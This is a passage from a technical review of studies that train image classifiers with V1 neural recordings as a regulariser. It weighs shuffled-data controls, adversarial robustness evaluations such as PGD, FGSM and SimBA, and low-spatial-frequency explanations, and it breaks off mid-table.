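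Federer and colleagues had found a smaller shift of the same kind, from 22.8% to 23.9% of errors. Shuffled V1 data also produced 23.9%, so the shift doesn't show that the network had learned from V1 which objects belong together.

### Random targets also raise accuracy

Both studies replaced the neural data with random substitutes that kept fewer and fewer of its properties. Federer and colleagues shuffled the responses of each neuron separately, so the population response for one image combined responses to many different images. This preserves each neuron's range of firing rates but destroys the link to the image and the relations between neurons. They also made two targets from Gaussian noise, one with the same mean and standard deviation as the V1 data (0.495 and 0.582) and the other with a mean of 5.

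The real responses gave only slightly higher accuracy than the shuffled ones. Noise that matched V1's mean and standard deviation gave lower accuracy than the real data but higher accuracy than the baseline. The researchers conclude that an arbitrary target is worse than one with V1-like statistics, and that the real target probably teaches the network about the distribution of responses.

The useful statistic could simply be the average cosine similarity between responses to different images. Because Federer and colleagues did not subtract the average response, two images with unrelated responses still have a positive cosine similarity. For noise with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is about μ²/(μ² + σ²), which gives 0.42 for the noise that matched V1 and 0.99 for the noise with a mean of 5. The V1-matched noise therefore trains the V1 block to keep photographs moderately distinct, while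 the noise with a mean of 5 trains it to represent them all almost identically, which is bad for any classifier.

This fits another of their results. As r increased, the units in the V1 block varied more from image to image, as they would if the target were pushing photographs apart. Accuracy rose with this variation only up to an r of 0.1. If spreading the images out is the main benefit, a target of 0.42 for every pair of photographs should work about as well as the shuffled data. Testing this would require no macaque recordings, but the paper doesn't include the experiment.

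Pirlot and colleagues ran a gentler shuffle, which assigned responses to the wrong images but preserved the structure of the recordings. They compared real and shuffled data at the best λ for each, a fairer comparison than the mouse study's, which used one weight for every target. The final accuracies were within 0.4 points, so by this measure at least 4.5 points of the 4.9-point gain, or about 92%, did not require the right response for each image. Noise with V1's mean and standard deviation had a similar effect, as did standard normal noise, which is not based on brain data.

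The real data came out slightly ahead, followed by the shuffled data, the noise matched to V1 and the standard noise. Pirlot and colleagues note that this order runs from most to least brain-like. If the four targets were equally good, this order would occur by chance one time in 24, so it is suggestive, but the differences are small. A lead of 0.4 percentage points is 40 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images.

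### Why a deep CCA network can match shuffled data

A network can learn from responses to the wrong images because the dataset is small enough to memorise. Each of the 956 images appears about 2,000 times during training, always with the same 800 numbers. Even a linear readout from 800 random numbers per image would match arbitrary values for the 956 images with a correlation of about 0.9, and the helper network is much more flexible than a linear readout.

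The network side has even more freedom, since a convolutional layer usually produces thousands of values per image. *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) notes that when either set has more variables than there are samples, CCA can find infinitely many pairs with a correlation of 1. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, warns that correlations on the training data are weak evidence of correlations in new data.

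Small batches add to the difficulty because they can make unrelated data look correlated. For 50 images, two unrelated sets of ten numbers per image would have canonical correlations of about 0.45 (root mean square). Andrew and colleagues got much better results when they calculated the correlation over the whole training set rather than over small batches. They also added a small constant to the variances to reduce spurious correlations.

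The flexibility that fixes the problems with similarity matching therefore also weakens the objective, because the V1 block need not become much like V1 if the helper networks can do most of the matching. Correlations on held-out images would show how much real structure the block had learned, but Pirlot and colleagues do not report any.

The contrast with Safarani and colleagues' shuffled control supports this reading. Their network had to predict shuffled responses to 100,000 images, too many to memorise easily through a few shared layers, and its clean accuracy fell. Shuffled targets for 956 images are much easier to fit, so they may interfere less with classification.

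Deep CCA also constrains the V1 block in a way that is unrelated to the brain. The ten weighted sums must be uncorrelated with one another, so the block's features must distinguish the images in at least ten independent ways. Any target with ten independent components would encourage this, including pure noise.

### Would an ordinary regulariser do as well?

Neither study compared its neural objective with an ordinary regulariser tuned as thoroughly. Pirlot and colleagues tried several values of λ and separately tuned the helper networks, but they took the classifier's learning rate, batch size and dropout from the earlier paper. A fair test would tune the baseline's learning rate, dropout, weight penalty and data augmentation over the same number of runs. It would choose the best settings on one set of images and report accuracy on another.

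λ may have changed the learning rate by accident. The layers after the V1 block learn only from the cross-entropy, which the joint loss multiplies by 1 − λ. Under plain gradient descent, a λ of 0.5 therefore has the same effect on those layers as reducing their learning rate from 0.01 to 0.005. At 0.75, the best setting for shuffled data, the effective rate is 0.0025. This change would occur with any target, real or random. It would help explain why the baseline stopped improving after about 40 passes while the networks with the neural objective gained about five more points. It can't easily explain why some of those networks were ahead very early in training, and the effect would mostly disappear with an optimiser such as Adam. Training the baseline at half the learning rate would show whether this explains the gains, and would take little compute.

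A regulariser can also impose a statistical property of V1 without using V1's responses. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) introduced a penalty that compares the variance of each pattern of joint activity with a target that declines roughly as 1/n, the rate found in mouse V1. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, tried other rates by making the variance decline as 1/n^α and penalising the difference between the network's α and a chosen value.

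Gerum and colleagues found no particular advantage in V1's α of about 1. A network with one fully connected hidden layer classified handwritten digits best with an α of around 3, though accuracy varied only between 93% and 95%. A small convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 best with an α below 1. Gerum and colleagues suggest that networks which learn a task well may arrive at an α near 1 without that value causing their success. These results weaken the idea that more brain-like statistics always improve accuracy. The paper shares four authors with the deep CCA study.

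A network can also become more similar to the brain without training on neural recordings. In *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), a penalty on the rate of decline changed how well neural activity and network features predicted each other. So if a neural objective makes a network more brain-like and more accurate, a general constraint on its features might have produced both changes.

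Better recordings could plausibly give the image code a larger role, because the monkeys were under anaesthesia, few neurons were recorded, and a noisy target behaves more like a shuffled one. Simulations in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* show that the principle can work. A small network trained to match the similarities inside an artificial teacher became more accurate on clean data than one trained only on the teacher's labels, at every training set size. But that teacher had learned the same classification task, so its features already separated the classes. V1 comes long before object recognition in the brain and may not contain such information.

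Federer and colleagues expected larger gains from using awake animals and recording more neurons. Safarani and colleagues later did both, but their network lost accuracy on clean images. Their architecture, dataset and objective were different, so this result doesn't refute the prediction, but it doesn't support the idea that a better V1 target improves ordinary classification.

The evidence favours an ordinary regularising effect as the explanation for the gain in clean accuracy. Random targets reproduce most of the gain, and changing the optimiser improves CORnet-Z nearly as much as the V1 target does. A well-tuned conventional regulariser would probably match the neural objective, though nobody has run that comparison on these networks. The image code could still matter for robustness. Pirlot and colleagues found that networks trained on real and shuffled targets were almost equally accurate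 on clean photographs but differed more when attacked.

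## Transfer across attacks, datasets and architectures

Random targets reproduce most of the gain in accuracy on ordinary photographs, but real V1 data have a clearer advantage under adversarial attack. Three of the V1 studies tested this. Li and colleagues attacked their mouse-trained networks using the networks' own gradients, and Pirlot and colleagues ran a simpler gradient attack on their macaque-trained networks. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, retrained the mouse version and used only black-box attacks. In all three, the neural objective made some attacks harder, but the improvement was small compared with that from adversarial training, and there was no benefit against one black-box attack.

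### The smallest change that fools a mouse-trained network

Li and colleagues measured robustness by the median size of the smallest change that fooled each network. For comparison, they quoted a result for the adversarial training method that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018.

| Training | Median L-infinity size | In steps of 1/255 | Median L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
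| With VGG-19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| With shuffled neural similarities | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| With neural similarities | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | 7.4 | Not reported |

An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels, so one step is 1/255 of the full range. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to one step can fool the neural-similarity network on more than half of the images. The usual CIFAR-10 benchmark allows eight steps (8/255), about nine times the median change needed to fool this network.

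The adversarially trained network's median is just under eight steps, so it should classify slightly fewer than half of the images correctly at 8/255. This is consistent with the 44% accuracy that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant networks, lists for Madry and colleagues' method.

An attack has to be 36% larger by L-infinity and 44% larger by L2 to fool the network trained with neural similarities than to fool the baseline. With shuffled similarities, the increases were 20% and 22%. About half of the improvement therefore does not seem to depend on how V1 responds to particular photographs, though this share is rough because the published values are rounded to one or two significant figures.

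For L-infinity, the researchers used projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the classification loss, and after each nudge it trims the total change back to the allowed size. They tried seven step sizes and up to 200 iterations, and kept the settings that worked best. For L2, they used an attack that starts from the far side of the decision:

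1. It takes a different photograph that the network assigns to another class.
2. It searches along the straight line between the two photographs for the point where the label changes.
3. It uses the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores to estimate which way the boundary between the classes runs.
4. It moves along the boundary to a point closer to the original photograph, then repeats the estimate from there.

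This attack found smaller changes than an established L2 attack on every network tested, so the final L2 results come from it alone.

The L2 and L-infinity results aren't quite consistent, though. If no pixel in a 32 by 32 grayscale image changes by more than 0.0034, the L2 size of the change is at most 0.0034 × 32, or 0.109. The median of the smallest L2 changes should therefore be no more than 0.109, but the paper reports 0.13. The other three networks trained without adversarial images show the same discrepancy. The L2 attack may have missed smaller changes that would have fooled the network. Alternatively, the network may have received the grayscale image as three identical colour channels, which would raise the limit to 0.19. The neural target does better on both measures, so its advantage probably holds, but the L2 values may overstate how robust the networks are.

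### When a failed attack does not mean a robust network

A gradient-based attack can fail even though a small, damaging change to the image exists, because the gradient doesn't lead the search towards it. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 can make the network look robust without making it harder to fool. The highest score stays the highest, so every image keeps its label and exactly the same changes fool the network. But if the correct class scores 2 and the only other class scores 0, the correct class has a probability of 0.88 before the multiplication, and the loss has a clear slope for an attack to follow. Afterwards the scores are 200 and 0, and the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the slope zero too. An attack that follows the loss then has no direction to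 move in, so the network looks perfectly robust.

Li and colleagues' L2 attack avoids this failure because it uses the difference between class scores instead of the loss. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes the gradient of that difference larger but doesn't change its direction.

Unlike many proposed defences, a neural objective affects only training, so the finished network has no extra component that could block gradients, such as a step that rounds the pixels. Training could still make the loss very flat or very jagged around each image, so a gradient attack alone can't establish robustness.

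Comparing white-box and black-box attacks helps to detect unreliable robustness evaluations. A white-box attack has more information, so it should do at least as well as a black-box attack. If the black-box attack does much better, the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated system for testing robustness, includes a threshold for this discrepancy among its reliability checks.

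### More attacks and two more measures of size

After submitting their paper, Li and colleagues added a supplement with a larger set of tests. They used newly trained networks whose neural targets gave even more weight to reliable neurons. They also added two measures of the size of a change to an image. L0 is the number of pixels that change, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. If one pixel changes by 0.2 and another by 0.1, L0 is 2 and L1 is 0.3.

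The new tests used several attacks, most specialised for particular measures. The researchers ran each attack five times at every setting and kept the smallest successful change for each image. This is sound because an attack that fails at one setting may succeed at another.

The supplement contradicts itself about which attacks the networks resisted better. According to its text, robustness increased markedly for L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, while L0 attacks worked equally well on all the networks. But according to the caption of the accompanying figure, robustness increased for L0, L1 and L-infinity attacks, with no mention of L2.

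The text is more likely to be right, because the main experiment also found an improvement in L2 and the researchers' argument against gradient masking depends on there being no improvement in L0. They reason that if the neural objective had merely hidden the gradients, the L0 attacks would also have succeeded less often. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because masking could affect some attacks more than others. If the text is right, the neural objective does not help against changes to a few pixels, even though it helps against smaller changes spread over many.

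Li and colleagues present the improvement on several measures as an advantage over adversarial training. A network trained against L-infinity attacks can remain vulnerable to other kinds of change, and they cite earlier work in which such networks did worse on other measures than undefended ones. A neural objective does not target any measure, so there is no reason to expect it to favour one. But Li and colleagues give no L2, L1 or L0 result for the adversarially trained network, and the L-infinity figure they quote for it, 0.029, is more than eight times the mouse-trained network's median. The mouse-trained network's robustness could be more even across measures and the network could still be easier to fool on every one.

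The researchers suggest that combining the two methods could produce a stronger defence, but they did not test this. A useful experiment would compare real and shuffled neural targets, each added to the same adversarial training, to find out whether the V1 data contribute anything that adversarial training does not already provide.

### A single-step attack on macaque-trained networks

Pirlot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image only once. It calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the same amount, ε:

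x_attacked = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

For an image with four pixels and gradients of 0.3, −0.1, 0.02 and −0.5, FGSM with an ε of 0.01 changes the pixels by +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01. If the loss were linear, it would rise by 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.5), or 0.0092, and no other change within the same L-infinity budget would raise it more. Real losses curve, so the best direction at the original image can be a poor one a short distance away. PGD recalculates the gradient at each step, so it usually finds changes that FGSM misses.

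The networks trained with neural data were more accurate than the baseline under weak and moderate attacks. Under strong attacks the difference vanished, and no network could recognise the images. Part of the lead over the baseline comes from these networks' higher accuracy on clean images. The network trained on real data was also more robust than the one trained on shuffled data, and this comparison is more informative because their final clean accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other. Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the brain's detailed representations of images, and not just their overall statistics, give some protection.

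In this comparison, the weight on the neural objective, λ, was 0.5 for the real data and 0.75 for the shuffled data, so the difference in robustness could come from λ instead of the data. A supplementary experiment used 0.75 for the real data, the shuffled data and both kinds of random noise. Models trained with the real data were still the most robust under weaker attacks, so λ does not explain the whole difference.

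The supplementary experiment also complicates the researchers' conclusion, because the target made of standard normal noise did better than the real data under stronger attacks. Both kinds of noise also did better than the shuffled recordings under these attacks. The researchers suspect that shuffled recordings hinder the network because they have the structure of real responses but are paired with the wrong images. If so, comparing real data with shuffled data overstates the benefit of matching responses to the right images, and pure noise is a fairer control. Compared with that control, real data has an advantage only under weaker attacks.

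FGSM is also a weak test of robustness because it takes only one step. Any target that increases the curvature of the loss around each image could make FGSM fail while leaving the network vulnerable to attacks that take many steps, such as PGD. Running PGD on the same networks would show whether real data still outperform shuffled data and noise. The paper doesn't give the brightness scale for ε, so its attack strengths can't be converted into steps of 1/255 or compared with the benchmark.

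### Black-box attacks on the mouse method

Attias and colleagues compared networks trained on Li and colleagues' neural similarities with ordinary networks and with networks trained on a target computed from pixels.

In a transfer attack, images were altered by applying FGSM to an ordinary network and then used to test the other networks. The networks trained on neural similarities classified these images more accurately than the ordinary ones did. But a network can resist changes designed for another network and still be easily fooled by changes designed for itself. The test therefore shows that the two kinds of network have different weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence of how large those weaknesses are.

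The neural networks also did better against the Boundary Attack, a black-box attack related to the L2 attack in the mouse study. It starts with a large change to the image that already fools the network, then shrinks that change by trial and error while keeping the label wrong. A larger final change suggests a more robust network if the attack has had time to finish. Attias and colleagues usually stopped it after 50 steps, although they ran 10,000 for a separate analysis. After 50 steps, the size of the remaining change may partly reflect how quickly the attack progresses on each network.

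The neural objective gave no useful protection against a third attack, SimBA, which needs only the network's output probabilities. SimBA picks a pixel, or a wave-like pattern across the image, and tries adding or subtracting a small fixed amount. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the change and moves on to another pixel or pattern. Attias and colleagues found that their pixel-based method was ineffective against SimBA and that the network with neural similarities performed almost identically.

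The white-box attacks in the mouse study should in principle be stronger than SimBA, a simple black-box attack. Yet the neural objective made the smallest successful change 36% to 44% larger under the white-box attacks and gave no apparent gain under SimBA. This pattern is a warning sign for gradient masking. It isn't proof, because the two studies trained separate networks and measured robustness differently, and a fairly crude attack like SimBA might miss a modest difference.

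Another explanation is that SimBA changes images differently. If Attias and colleagues ran it on individual pixels, the early steps would alter only a few of them, and in the mouse study's supplement the neural objective gave no benefit against attacks that minimised the number of changed pixels. Running SimBA separately on pixels and on wave-like patterns would test this. The paper does not analyse why the method fails.

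### What a convincing evaluation requires

New attacks often defeat published defences, so researchers have adopted two complementary standards for testing them, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, some white-box and some black-box, that needs no tuning for each network. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four. Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works.

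Adaptive attacks are still necessary because a defence can happen to block every attack in a fixed set. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations for this reason. One entry adds a step called MeanSparse to an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that replaces the added step with a smoother approximation when calculating gradients. Another entry, k-Winners-Take-All, switches off all but the most active units in each layer. Its accuracy falls from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when the attacker restarts the search many times.

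None of the three V1 studies reports AutoAttack results. The mouse study predates AutoAttack but comes closest to its standard, because it combined several white-box attacks, tuned their settings and kept the strongest result for each image. The small improvement it found is therefore fairly credible, apart from the doubts that SimBA raises. The evidence from Pirlot and colleagues is much weaker because it comes from a single one-step attack. Attias and colleagues used no white-box attacks on their networks, so they could not check whether gradient-based attacks and black-box searches gave consistent results.

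This gap would be easy to close. Li and colleagues released their trained networks, and Attias and colleagues released their code. The trained networks are ordinary ResNets, so AutoAttack would run on them without modification. A perturbation budget smaller than 8/255 would be more informative, because every version would probably score close to zero at 8/255.

### How far the benchmark has moved

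The best confirmed result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is now 73.71%, from a large network that trained on adversarial images and an additional 300 million synthetic pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found in July 2026 that the newest entries in this ranking dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind current research. These figures from RobustBench give an idea of the range:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
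|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Penalty on the curvature of the loss | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Restriction on features in hidden layers | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The third and fourth rows are useful comparisons for a neural objective because both methods add a constraint to training. The curvature penalty directly limits how sharply the loss bends around each training image, which affects how the network responds to small changes in the image. The other method pushes the hidden features of different classes apart, and its robustness almost disappears under this test. A V1 target also constrains hidden features and uses only clean photographs, so it does not directly limit the effect of small adversarial changes. The modest results in the mouse study are what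 one would expect from such a constraint.

For CIFAR-100, which Pirlot and colleagues used, the best confirmed accuracy under attack on RobustBench is much lower, at 42.66%, from a network with a clean accuracy of 75.22%. Resisting attacks is harder with 100 classes, partly because more of the wrong classes resemble the right one.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, a loss that a neural objective mostly avoids. Bunzel compared 184 attack-resistant networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. On clean images, the resistant networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity benchmark and 17.5 points less accurate for CIFAR-100. The mouse-trained network lost only a little clean accuracy, and the best macaque-trained ones gained some. But a neural objective isn't a substitute for adversarial training,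 because it leaves a network easy to fool at an attack budget of one brightness step. It could more realistically be used against ordinary noise, or as a small addition to a stronger defence.

### A second dataset for the mouse target

The attack results all come from small images, and most of the mouse evidence comes from ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues repeated their noise experiment with ResNet-34, a network from the same family with about twice as many layers, on grayscale CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. They trained five networks with the real neural target, five with the shuffled target and five with no target.

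They report that the real target again gave the best accuracy under Gaussian noise, so the benefit is not limited to a ten-class problem or to one depth of network. Unlike the original experiment, the repetition did not include the VGG-19 target or adversarial attacks, and the paper plots the accuracies without giving the numbers.

This test also keeps several conditions the same. Both datasets consist of 32 by 32 pixel images, both networks have the same basic design, and the neural target comes from the same mice and the same 5,000 photographs. An independent test would use new recordings, a different predictor and a network from another family.

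The original network and the repetition both used grayscale images, whereas the standard benchmarks use colour, which gives an attacker three values per pixel to change instead of one. Copying a grayscale change with an L2 size of 0.13 into all three colour channels triples the sum of squares, so the size becomes 0.23. The CIFAR-10 benchmark for L2 attacks allows changes of up to 0.5. L-infinity sizes stay the same in this conversion, but a colour network could still have weaknesses that grayscale tests can't reveal, such as sensitivity to small shifts in hue.

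### Smaller gains on a stronger network

Pirlot and colleagues tested whether their deep CCA objective would also help a more accurate classifier by repeating the experiment with ResNet-50. Without neural data, ResNet-50 reached 68.14% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 47.4% for CORnet-Z. They attached the neural objective to the last convolutional layer of the network's second block, which was the most brain-like according to Brain-Score. They trained three networks at each of four values of λ.

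| λ | ResNet-50 accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 68.14% |
| 0.01 | 68.54% |
| 0.1 | 68.61% |
| 0.25 | Below baseline |
| 0.5 | Below baseline |

The largest gain on ResNet-50 was 0.47 points, or 47 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 4.9 points on CORnet-Z. The neural objective removed about 9% of CORnet-Z's errors but only 1.5% of ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50's stronger baseline, which left less room for improvement, doesn't account for the difference.

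The best settings for CORnet-Z did not carry over to ResNet-50. A λ of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy on CORnet-Z but made ResNet-50 worse. CORnet-Z did best with the neural objective applied throughout training, while ResNet-50 did best with it applied only for the first 10 of 200 epochs. Anyone applying the method to a new network would therefore have to tune both settings again, and a bad choice could make the network worse.

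Pirlot and colleagues suggest that the objective helps less, or even hurts, when a network already forms precise representations of its own. Another possible explanation is that the ResNet-50 runs already used two standard methods for improving accuracy on new images: randomly flipping and rotating the training images, and lowering the learning rate in stages. If the neural objective works mainly as an ordinary regulariser, it should help less when training already includes other good regularisers, and it did help less in these runs.

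The half-point gain is also uncertain because it comes from the best of four settings with three runs each, and picking the best setting can inflate the gain by chance. Weights of 0.01 and 0.1 gave similar results, which makes pure chance less likely, but it is odd that a tenfold increase made almost no difference. The ResNet-50 experiment did not include shuffled or random targets for comparison, so it is unclear whether the neural data mattered, and the researchers ran no attacks on these networks.

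### Full-size photographs, transformers and new kinds of image

None of the V1 studies trained a classifier on full-size ImageNet. The largest classification problem in these studies is Tiny ImageNet, which Safarani and colleagues used for their corruption tests. It has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide, while standard ImageNet has 1,000 classes and classifiers usually receive its photographs at about 224 pixels wide.

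Moving to larger images would require more computation and would also change how a network's layers line up with V1. In Safarani and colleagues' network, each unit in the layer matched to V1 covers about 1.7 degrees of the monkey's visual field. If the same scene were 224 pixels wide instead of 64, each unit would cover only about half a degree. To compensate, researchers would have to match a later layer, enlarge the filters or shrink the images before the comparison with V1. Each choice would affect which details the neural objective preserves.

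Training a classifier to match mouse visual cortex might reduce clean accuracy more on full-size photographs than on CIFAR-10, where the loss is small. Mice see little fine detail, which suits CIFAR-10's small images reasonably well. But a classifier may need fine texture to distinguish similar breeds of dog in full-size photographs, and training it to match a coarse representation could discourage it from using that texture.

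All the networks in these studies are convolutional. A vision transformer instead divides the image into square patches and can combine information from distant patches from its first layer. A transformer could still be trained by similarity matching, which needs only a list of features for each image. But it may match the same target with different features, which might be less robust to noise. In the earlier work on artificial teachers, distilling a convolutional network into a transformer did little to pass on how the network handles shifts.

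Adversarial training already transfers to vision transformers. RobustBench lists one, XCiT, with 57.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. The method trains directly on images altered to cause errors, so it relies less on the features that a particular architecture tends to learn.

Li and colleagues expected a neural objective to help with domain shift, but their paper gives no data on it. In domain shift, the test images come from a different source or have a different style from the training images, as when a network trained on photographs has to recognise sketches of the same objects. Corruption tests don't cover this, because they use degraded versions of the same kind of photograph the network was trained on.

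Sketches would be a good test for V1 training because they keep the edges of objects and remove most of the texture. Safarani and colleagues found signs that their macaque-trained network put more emphasis on edges. The network should lose less accuracy on sketches than its baseline does if that emphasis reflects a better way of recognising objects, but there is little reason to expect a benefit if it only makes the network less sensitive to pixel noise.

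### Which combinations researchers have tested

The studies differ in species, neural objective, network and dataset at once, so it is hard to attribute differences between their results to any one of these. For example, no combination of network and dataset has been tested with both mouse and macaque targets. Each row of the table is a separate combination of species, objective, network and dataset, and the results compare the network trained on real neural data with its own baseline.

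| Study | V1 data | Neural objective | Network | Images to classify | Clean accuracy | Noise or corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse | Similarity matching | ResNet-18 | Grayscale CIFAR-10 | Slightly lower | Better under Gaussian noise | Better under PGD and a gradient-based boundary attack |
| Li and colleagues | Mouse | Similarity matching | ResNet-34 | Grayscale CIFAR-100 | Not stated | Better under Gaussian noise | **Not tested** |
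| Attias and colleagues | Mouse, same recordings | Similarity matching | ResNet-18 | Grayscale CIFAR-10 | Not stated | Better under Gaussian noise | Better under transfer and Boundary attacks, no useful gain under SimBA |
| Federer and colleagues | Anaesthetised macaque | Similarity matching | CORnet-Z and VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | Higher | **Not tested** (wrong training labels only) | **Not tested** |
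| Safarani and colleagues | Awake macaque | Response prediction | VGG-19 | Grayscale Tiny ImageNet | 3 points lower | Better on 9 of 14 corruptions | **Not tested** |
| Pirlot and colleagues | Anaesthetised macaque | Deep CCA | CORnet-Z | CIFAR-100 | 4.9 points higher | **Not tested** | Better under weak and moderate FGSM |
| Pirlot and colleagues | Anaesthetised macaque | Deep CCA | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.5 points higher at best | **Not tested** | **Not tested** |

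## Whether low spatial frequencies and pixel similarity explain the gains

In both the mouse study and the macaque co-training study, real V1 targets made networks more resistant to noise than shuffled ones did, but neither study identified which property of V1 was responsible. Later papers have proposed two candidates, and engineers could reproduce either without recording from an animal. One is a reliance on low spatial frequencies, the coarse content of an image, which pixel noise disturbs less than fine detail. The other is that V1 may respond similarly to two photographs mainly because their pixels are similar, in which case pixel similarities calculated from the photographs would be equally good training targets.

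### Hybrid images

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested the low-frequency explanation on a mouse-trained ResNet-18 and a macaque-trained VGG-19. They mainly used hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another from a different class. Five of the nine researchers had worked on the 2019 mouse study.

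A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with its own spatial frequency, orientation, strength and position. To make a hybrid of a dog and a lorry, the researchers would take every wave up to a chosen mixing frequency from the dog and every wave above it from the lorry, then turn the result back into an image:

hybrid = F⁻¹[M × F(dog) + (1 − M) × F(lorry)]

F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ its inverse. M is 1 for frequencies up to the mixing frequency and 0 above it. If the mixing frequency is very low, the hybrid is nearly all lorry, and if it is very high, nearly all dog. At some mixing frequency in between, which the researchers call the reversal frequency, the network is equally likely to predict either class. A network that relies on coarse content has a lower reversal frequency because it switches to "dog" when the hybrid includes fewer of the dog image's frequencies.

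They measured the reversal frequency as a fraction of the Nyquist frequency, the frequency of the finest stripes a pixel grid can hold, where light and dark pixels alternate. On CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images, the Nyquist frequency is 16 cycles across the image. The reversal frequency was 0.528 (8.4 cycles) for the baseline and 0.371 (5.9 cycles) for the mouse-trained network. If the two photographs are mixed at 7 cycles, the baseline therefore tends to classify the result as "lorry" and the mouse-trained network as "dog".

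| Measure | Baseline ResNet-18 | Mouse-trained | Baseline VGG-19 | Macaque-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal frequency (fraction of Nyquist) | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |
| Half-power frequency of attacks (cycles per pixel) | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Attack size that fools the network half the time (steps of 1/255) | 1.25 | 2.89 | 1.84 | 2.46 |

The macaque target also lowered the reversal frequency, but by less than the mouse target did (12% compared with 30%). Both reductions are much larger than the variation between sets of hybrids.

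The second row gives the frequency below which half of an attack's power lies, calculated for the smallest successful change to each of 1,000 images. Independent pixel noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, would give about 0.40. Attacks on the baseline ResNet had a higher value and attacks on the mouse-trained network a lower one, as one would expect if the mouse-trained network had stopped relying on fine detail. For the macaque-trained network the shift was only 0.010, less than the standard deviation of either estimate.

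The attack sizes in the last row add to the evidence on the macaque method, which Safarani and colleagues had tested only on corruptions. Co-training made the change needed to fool the network 34% larger. The frequency of the attacks barely moved, so a shift away from fine detail doesn't easily explain this gain. The mouse target made the needed change 131% larger, compared with 36% in the 2019 study. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer, chosen at random, which generally takes a larger change than producing any wrong answer. All these comparisons are with a baseline, so they don't show how much a shuffled target would have shifted the frequencies.

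### Gains by frequency band

If networks with a neural objective rely less on fine detail, they should gain most on corruptions that add fine detail. Li and colleagues sorted the 15 common corruptions into three bands by their Fourier spectra:

| Band | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Low | Snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast |
| Medium | Motion, zoom, defocus and glass blur, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation |
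| High | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |

The mouse-trained and macaque-trained networks both gained most in the high band. The original macaque results fit this pattern. The low band consists entirely of weather corruptions and contrast, and Safarani and colleagues found no overall improvement on the weather corruptions and the lowest ratio of all on contrast. Fog, for example, changes the broad pattern of brightness across a picture, so a network that depends on broad patterns has no obvious protection against it.

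The difference between the two species also makes sense in terms of spatial frequency. Mouse V1 neurons typically prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree and macaque ones about 2.43, but for a classifier the relevant measure is cycles per image. The mice saw photographs about 67.5 degrees high, so Li and colleagues estimate a preference of 2.7 cycles per image. The macaques saw photographs 6.7 degrees across, which gives 16.3 cycles. The macaque estimate is probably too high for the network, because its input was a 64-pixel crop at 14 pixels per degree, which spans about 4.6 degrees and gives about 11 cycles. That is still about a third of the highest frequency a 64-pixel image can hold, so training a network to match macaque V1 should make it ignore fine detail much less than training it to match mouse V1.

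The paper attributes the robustness of neurally trained networks "partly" to low frequencies in its abstract, but "mainly" to them in its discussion. "Mainly" is plausible for the mouse target, but "partly" fits the evidence better for the macaque target, and the researchers speculate that macaque V1 encodes other robust features.

### Blurring instead of neural data

Lower reversal frequencies in robust networks don't prove that the frequency shift causes robustness. To test this more directly, the researchers built the shift into a network by hand. They put a fixed blurring layer in front of an ordinary ResNet-18, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weight at a horizontal distance Δx and vertical distance Δy is

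w = (1/Z) exp(−(Δx² + Δy²) / 2σ²)

Z makes the weights add up to 1, and σ sets the width of the blur. The main version used σ = 1.5 pixels because this gave a clean accuracy of around 90% on CIFAR-10, similar to that of other robust networks.

A blur of this kind multiplies a wave with a frequency of f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). On a 32-pixel image, a σ of 1.5 has the following effect:

| Cycles across the image | Strength remaining |
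|---|---|
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 50% |
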